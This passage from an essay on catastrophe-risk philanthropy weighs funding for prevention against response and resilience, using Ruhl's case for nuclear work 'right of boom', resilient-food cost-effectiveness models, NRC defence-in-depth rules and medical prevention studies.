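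Even then, the advantage may be much smaller than the difference in spending. On the rising-cost curve from the budget example, the next dollar cuts a layer's pass probability by the fraction 1/(a + s), where a is the cost of the first halving and s is past spending. Suppose prevention has received $510 million and response $17 million, a ratio of 30 to 1.

| Cost of first halving at prevention | Cost of first halving at response | Effect of the next dollar at response, relative to prevention |
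|---|---|---|
| $10 million | $10 million | 19 times |
| $100 million | $100 million | 5.2 times |
| $1 billion | $1 billion | 1.5 times |
| $100 million | $1 billion | 0.6 times |

The advantage comes close to 30 only if the first halving costs very little compared with past spending. If every halving costs the same, past spending makes no difference.

### Ruhl's case for work after a first nuclear strike

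The figures in that example are close to real ones. In *Philanthropy to the right of boom*, Christian Ruhl of Founders Pledge, a charity that advises entrepreneurs on giving, argues for nuclear work "right of boom" because it is neglected. This work acts after someone uses a nuclear weapon, for example by keeping a limited war from growing, ending it, or feeding the survivors. Work "left of boom" acts before any such use, and includes disarmament, non-proliferation and peace activism.

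In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Ruhl compared the two kinds of work to road safety. Traffic lights and driving licences prevent crashes, but cars also have seatbelts and airbags because crashes happen anyway. Ruhl thinks the world has almost nothing like seatbelts to limit the harm if a nuclear war happens.

Ruhl argues that the largest wars would be far worse than the others. If a terrorist attack with a nuclear weapon killed 100,000 people and an all-out war killed a billion, focusing on the war would be 10,000 times as effective, other things being equal. Ruhl also argues that funders should diversify, and include some projects that would help in the worst cases, because nobody knows which projects work. Experts disagree even about whether a promise never to use nuclear weapons first would be desirable. Philanthropists have put very little money into projects for the worst cases, mostly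 for reasons unrelated to whether they work. Ruhl concludes that the next dollar should go to the right of boom, where it might do at least 30 times as much good.

To estimate neglect, Ruhl searched a database of peace and security grants, along with other funders' records, and read the grant descriptions. Counting every grant that was or might have been right of boom, Ruhl found that such work received at most one-thirtieth of the money. The grants listed total about $16.7 million. James Acton of the Carnegie Endowment told Ruhl that even one-thirtieth seemed too high. Ruhl told 80,000 Hours that philanthropic funding for the whole field had averaged about $47 million a year and would fall to about $32 million after its largest funder, the MacArthur Foundation, withdrew.

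Nearly half the grant money went to research at Rutgers University on the effects of nuclear war, and about a quarter to growing food after a catastrophe. Of the grants that Ruhl counted as clearly right of boom, only one, for $400,000, was explicitly for research on controlling escalation. Ruhl emphasises this work most, and it is far more neglected than one would infer from the headline figure. David Denkenberger, who researches emergency food, added in an online comment that much of the research on the effects of nuclear war is really meant to help prevent one. On that view, spending on response and resilience might be a hundredth of spending on prevention.

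### What the worst cases add

Ruhl writes that almost all the harm from nuclear war lies well to the right of boom (the first nuclear strike). This is plausible, but it is no reason to prefer work on that stage, because preventing the first strike also prevents the all-out war that might follow it.

As with the staged losses discussed earlier, a far worse final stage makes equal proportional cuts at the two layers almost equally valuable, but it cannot make the later cut more valuable than the earlier one.

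The severity of the largest wars does matter for choosing among prevention projects. A programme that mainly stops terrorists from getting a bomb may prevent many first strikes but few all-out wars, since most of the strikes it prevents would not have escalated.

### Whether the projects' chances of success offset each other

Ruhl takes the idea of "robust diversification" from an earlier Founders Pledge guide to climate philanthropy. It partly means combining strategies so that if one disappoints, another is likely to do well. This is good advice for a chain of layers, even for a funder who cares only about average risk. Suppose a prevention project and an escalation project each have a 50% chance of cutting their layer's pass probability by 80%, and otherwise achieve nothing.

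| How the projects' success is related | Average share of the risk left |
|---|---|
| Both succeed or both fail | 52% |
| Independent | 36% |
| Exactly one succeeds | 20% |

Ruhl gives little reason to think that prevention and escalation control belong in the bottom row. The same distrust between governments might defeat both kinds of work, though Ruhl points out that nuclear wars could be very hard to prevent but easy to limit. A government that doesn't answer a hotline in a crisis, for example, may well not answer it in a war. Ruhl told 80,000 Hours that in 2001, after an American spy plane made an emergency landing on a Chinese island, American leaders repeatedly tried to reach their Chinese counterparts on the hotline and nobody answered.

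### Why the work is neglected

Ruhl accepts that neglect alone is not a reason to fund something, since funders may have stayed away for good reasons. The Founders Pledge report considers eight explanations for the neglect, several of which have no bearing on whether the work is effective. For example, foundation boards may fear looking hawkish, and researchers may not apply because they expect a refusal. Acton thought people on the left did not want to admit anyone could control a nuclear war, while people on the right did not want to look like Dr. Strangelove.

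Two of the explanations would be good reasons to stay away: the work might be futile, or it might be dangerous.

Ruhl wrote that some funders might see escalation control as futile because they believe a nuclear war is almost certain to escalate. A commenter replied that they need only believe that *philanthropists* cannot affect escalation, since leaders themselves struggle to control it and fewer people make the decisions once a war begins. Ruhl agreed that this was probably the biggest problem with escalation control, but still expected some easy gains because so few people had worked on it. Ruhl suggested studying how to keep a war with North Korea limited, how China views communication during a war, and how escalation works among three large nuclear powers.

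*Global Catastrophic Nuclear Risk*, a later Founders Pledge guide for donors, still describes the tractability of escalation control as unknown, which is the main crux. If nobody knows whether money can help, spending a few million dollars to find out may be excellent value, and Ruhl notes that such research could also show that limited wars rarely stay limited. This argument supports a large programme less strongly.

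Preparing for nuclear war may be dangerous because it makes such a war look winnable or survivable. Ruhl answers that accidents can start wars anyway, and that civil defence might deter an attacker by making the effects of an attack less certain. But a study of Chinese strategy that Ruhl cites makes the worry more concrete. It reports that many Chinese experts believe nobody could control escalation, and that this belief restrains leaders from even limited nuclear use. Suppose a project halved the chance that a limited strike escalates, but the added confidence made leaders twice as likely to launch one. The risk of all-out war would stay the same, and there would be twice as many limited strikes.

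### Whose money counts, and when

Denkenberger also pointed out that neglect does not prove that response and resilience are highly cost-effective, and recommended models that estimate cost-effectiveness directly. Ruhl found the models helpful and planned to cite them.

Vasco Grilo objected that Ruhl had counted only past spending. After a nuclear attack, governments would spend enormous sums on limiting the damage, but it would be too late to spend on prevention. With a 0.1% chance of full-scale nuclear war in a year, and $1 trillion of spending if it happened, the expected spending to the right of boom would be $1 billion for that year. That is 60 times what Ruhl found philanthropists had spent there from 2012 to 2022, and twice what they had spent to the left, so by this measure prevention is the neglected layer.

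The comparison sets future government money against past philanthropy, and leaves out what governments already spend on deterrence and diplomacy. Money that arrives after an attack is also a poor substitute for some kinds of preparation, such as a hotline, which has to exist before leaders need it. Grilo acknowledged that it is hard to find good solutions in a hurry, but thought later spending would benefit from knowing who was fighting and why. He was not confident that spending in advance was better overall. The answer probably differs between projects. Governments could still buy food after a war began, but they would not have time for ten years of research on growing it without sunlight.

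Existing government work creates a similar difficulty. US Strategic Command, which plans for nuclear war, does some work to the right of boom, but Ruhl could not measure how much, partly because of secrecy. If governments already spend billions on each side, the difference between $510 million and $17 million from philanthropists is weak evidence of where the next dollar will do the most good. Acton saw the government's interest as an advantage, because it is easier to change policy on a subject that officials already care about. That could be a good reason to fund the work, but a different one from neglect.

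### The case for prevention first

The philosopher Nick Bostrom has argued that humanity cannot manage existential risks by trial and error, because nobody would be able to learn from the first failure. People must therefore foresee the dangers and act in advance. This argument applies equally to the prevention layer and to stocking a shelter, since both have to happen in advance. When Bostrom writes about preventing existential risks, he means preventing the final outcome, which all three layers help to do.

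There are better arguments for prevention. If people also care about disasters that humanity survives, an equal proportional reduction is worth at least as much at an earlier layer. Grilo's point about timing also favors prevention, since it is the only layer that nobody can improve after a catastrophe has begun. But a large enough difference in cost would outweigh both arguments.

### The case for resilience

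Denkenberger and several co-authors have built models to estimate the value of *resilient foods*, which people could produce with little or no sunlight, such as mushrooms grown on dead trees. In *Cost-effectiveness of interventions for alternate food in the United States* (2017), Denkenberger and Pearce put the chance of full-scale nuclear war at about 0.3% per year, and the chance that such a war would cause mass starvation in the United States at about 20%. Multiplying these gives 0.06% per year, or nearly 6% over a century. In *Cost-Effectiveness of Interventions for Alternate Food to Address Agricultural Catastrophes Globally* (2016), Denkenberger, Pearce and colleagues estimate that even a smaller shock, the loss of 10% of the world's agriculture, could lead to about 500 million deaths.

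The boldest claim is that resilient foods are more cost-effective than work on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can match people at nearly everything. Denkenberger, Sandberg and colleagues (2022), in *Long term cost-effectiveness of resilient foods for global catastrophes*, ran the comparison many times with random values for the uncertain inputs. A version that drew partly on a survey of researchers gave 98% confidence in this claim for the next dollar and 84% for the 100 millionth.

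In *Long Term Cost-Effectiveness of Interventions for Loss of Electricity/Industry*, Denkenberger, Sandberg and colleagues use a companion model for disasters that knock out electricity and industry. They find between 50% and 88% confidence that spending about $40 million on preparing for such disasters would be more cost-effective than AGI safety. Their conclusion that some preparation is worth funding now reversed only when they set four inputs of one version, or seven of another, to pessimistic values at the same time. They still think AGI safety is more important and should get more money in total. These views are consistent because a cause that deserves less money overall can still be the best use of the next dollar if it has received almost none.

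These confidence levels describe how often one option does better in the model, not by how much, and they are only as reliable as the inputs, several of which are disputable. Grilo's illustration used a 0.1% annual chance of nuclear war, a third of the figure in the 2017 model, which reduces the benefit of preparing for nuclear war proportionally. Models of nuclear winter are controversial, and Founders Pledge calls the science "shoddy". The benchmark has also changed, because AI has advanced a great deal since 2022. Denkenberger also has an interest in the answer, because he co-founded ALLFED, which works on resilient foods.

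Another disputed input is whether food plans would make war more likely. An update to the model, *Cost-Effectiveness of Foods for Global Catastrophes*, allows for this possibility. A reply in the discussion *Should we be spending no less on alternate foods* argues that the ability to kill half of an enemy's population would be enough to deter war even if the survivors could eat.

Suppose a full-scale war kills 500 million people directly and has a 20% chance of causing a famine that kills 4 billion more. The expected toll per war is 1.3 billion, and food plans that halve the famine deaths would reduce it to 0.9 billion. To cancel that benefit, the plans would have to make war 44% more likely, which seems a lot for a programme that most leaders might never hear about.

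These models compare AI safety with resilience to a different group of threats, so even if all the inputs are right, they do not show that resilience is a better layer than prevention. To rank the layers against nuclear war, one would have to evaluate a project for preventing nuclear war with the same model.

### The balanced portfolio

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues recommend significant investment in every layer when the budget is large and each layer has a decent chance of stopping the threat. They do not specify what share each layer should get.

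The 2020 paper's advice mostly concerns what the world should spend in total on a given risk, while Ruhl's concerns what a donor should do next. The two fit together well, because a small donor can best move the world towards a balanced portfolio by funding only the layer that is furthest below its share. Ruhl cited the 2020 paper in support of layered defence. To choose that layer, however, a donor has to know roughly what the best portfolio looks like, and the paper does not provide that.

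### Where one layer ends and the next begins

All these recommendations treat layers as natural units, but the boundaries between layers depend partly on which catastrophe one is trying to stop. Ruhl preferred "left" and "right" of boom to "prevention, response, and resilience" because keeping a limited nuclear war limited also prevents an all-out one. The same work is a response to the first strike and prevention of the all-out war. Ruhl lists deterrence on both sides of boom, since threats of retaliation may discourage both a first strike and a second.

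Dividing a layer into parts leaves the total risk unchanged. If response consists of detecting an outbreak and then containing it, its pass probability of 0.50 might be 0.80 × 0.625. A project that halves either part halves the whole, so cost per halving is a fair measure however one draws the boundaries. The simpler rules do not have this property:

| Rule | Choice with three layers | A different way to draw the boundaries | New choice |
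|---|---|---|---|
| Strengthen the weakest layer | Response (0.50) | Divide prevention (0.20) into steps of 0.25 and 0.80 | The second step of prevention |
| Go where a percentage point counts most | Resilience (0.01) | Divide resilience into three steps of about 0.215 | Prevention (0.20) |
| Fund the layer with the least money | Response ($20 million) | Divide prevention's $100 million into $90 million for laboratory rules and $10 million for screening orders of DNA | Screening |

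The second and fourth columns describe the same situation. An analyst who wanted to favour some part of prevention could always divide that part into smaller steps until one looked weak or poorly funded.

A rule that gives every layer an equal share of the money has the same problem. The International Atomic Energy Agency's scheme for nuclear plants, as Nuclear Engineering International lists it, has three levels that act before the reactor core is damaged and two that act afterwards. The American regulator counts two layers before and two after. Equal shares at the same plant would put 60% of the money into preventing core damage under the first scheme and 50% under the second.

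### How the American nuclear regulator uses balance

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) requires balance between layers of protection, but not equal shares. Its Regulatory Guide 1.174, *An Approach for Using Probabilistic Risk Assessment in Risk-Informed Decisions* (2018), applies to plant owners who want to change the design or operating rules that the NRC has approved. The four layers are a robust plant, prevention of core damage if something goes wrong, containment of radioactive material if the core is damaged, and protection of the public if material escapes.

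Owners must preserve "a reasonable balance" among these layers, which, according to the guide, does not mean an equal split. In practice, they show that the change would not significantly weaken any layer. They may support the case with risk calculations but cannot rely on those alone.

The NRC's reason is that a risk calculation leaves out whatever nobody has thought of. Suppose an owner could make core damage ten times rarer, from 1 in 100,000 per year to 1 in a million, and asked to remove a containment system that stops nine releases out of ten. The calculated risk of a major release would stay at 1 in a million per year.

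The comparison changes if there is a 1% chance that the analysts have missed something and core damage will really happen once in 1,000 years, and a separate 1% chance that containment would not work at all. The average risk of a release is then about 2 in a million per year with the original design and about 11 in a million with the new one, which has no second layer to prevent a release if the analysts are wrong. Two moderately good layers are therefore safer here than a single layer that looks excellent, even though the two designs had the same estimated risk before these possible errors were included.

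The NRC still sees defence in depth this way. As of May 2026, a section of the federal regulations titled *Defense in Depth* requires the commercial nuclear plants it covers to have enough defence in depth to compensate for uncertainties in their safety analysis.

This is a good argument against abandoning a layer, and it should carry over to extinction risks, where the probabilities are much less certain than a reactor's. But a funder cannot use it to decide which layer to improve next. The guide also starts from the presumption that the existing plant has an acceptable balance, which nobody can presume about humanity's defences.

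Regulators can also use balance as an excuse. In *The Role of Defense in Depth in a Risk-Informed Regulatory System*, the NRC's own advisers complained about "seemingly arbitrary appeals to defense in depth". They had seen regulators use such appeals to avoid changes that quantitative risk analysis seemed to support, such as changes to the limits on leaks from steam generator tubes. It probably did not help that people have not always defined the term consistently, as Drouin, Wagner and colleagues (2016) note in *Historical Review and Observations of Defense-in-Depth*, a history written for the NRC.

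### Prevention and treatment in medicine

Medicine is one of the few fields with enough data to compare prevention with later intervention. During the 2008 American presidential campaign, several candidates said that preventing disease would save a lot of money. *Does Preventive Care Save Money?* (Cohen, Neumann and Weinstein, 2008) tested this claim against a registry of published studies.

They used 1,500 estimates of cost-effectiveness in 599 articles from 2000 to 2005. Each estimate was the extra cost of a measure divided by the extra *quality-adjusted life years* (QALYs) it produced, where one QALY is a year of life in perfect health. According to the extract in Angry Bear's *Measuring costs in health care*, they classed 279 of the estimates as prevention and 1,221 as treatment.

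Cohen and his co-authors, quoted in The Skeptical OB's *An ounce of prevention is worth … only an ounce of cure*, concluded that opportunities for efficient investment were "roughly equal for prevention and treatment". Both preventive measures and treatments ranged from those that save money to those that cost a great deal for little benefit. The economist Louise Russell, quoted in NCPA's *An Obituary*, reports that less than 20% of the preventive measures saved money, as did a similar percentage of the treatments.

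Preventive measures differed enormously in cost-effectiveness. *An Ounce of Prevention* (Newhouse, 2020) gives examples from the same registry. Screening newborns for a rare metabolic disorder costs about $160 per QALY. Screening every 65-year-old with high blood pressure for diabetes costs $590,000 per QALY, and giving antibiotics to children with certain heart problems before they have a urinary catheter costs $10 million. Someone who chose prevention over treatment and then picked a measure at random could pay over 60,000 times more per QALY than someone who picked well. Cost-effectiveness can also vary with who receives a measure. Cholesterol drugs, for instance, are much better value for people at high risk of heart disease.

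The result also depends on how prevention is distinguished from treatment. Cohen and his co-authors counted measures that slow an existing disease as treatment, including implanted defibrillators for some heart patients. Newhouse counted drugs that reduce the chance of a second heart attack as prevention.

The study has serious limits as evidence about catastrophes. Researchers choose which measures to evaluate, so the published estimates are not a fair sample of everything doctors could do. Most measures in the study concerned different diseases, so it did not compare preventing a disease with treating that same disease. As Newhouse warns, the published figures are averages, while a funder needs to know what the next dollar would achieve.

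The largest difference is that doctors can count how many patients get better, while estimates for shelters or hotlines rest mainly on judgement because nobody can count extinctions. The medical study shows that, in a field with far better data, a funder learns very little about a project's value from knowing whether it is prevention or treatment. It cannot show that prevention and resilience are equally good investments against extinction.
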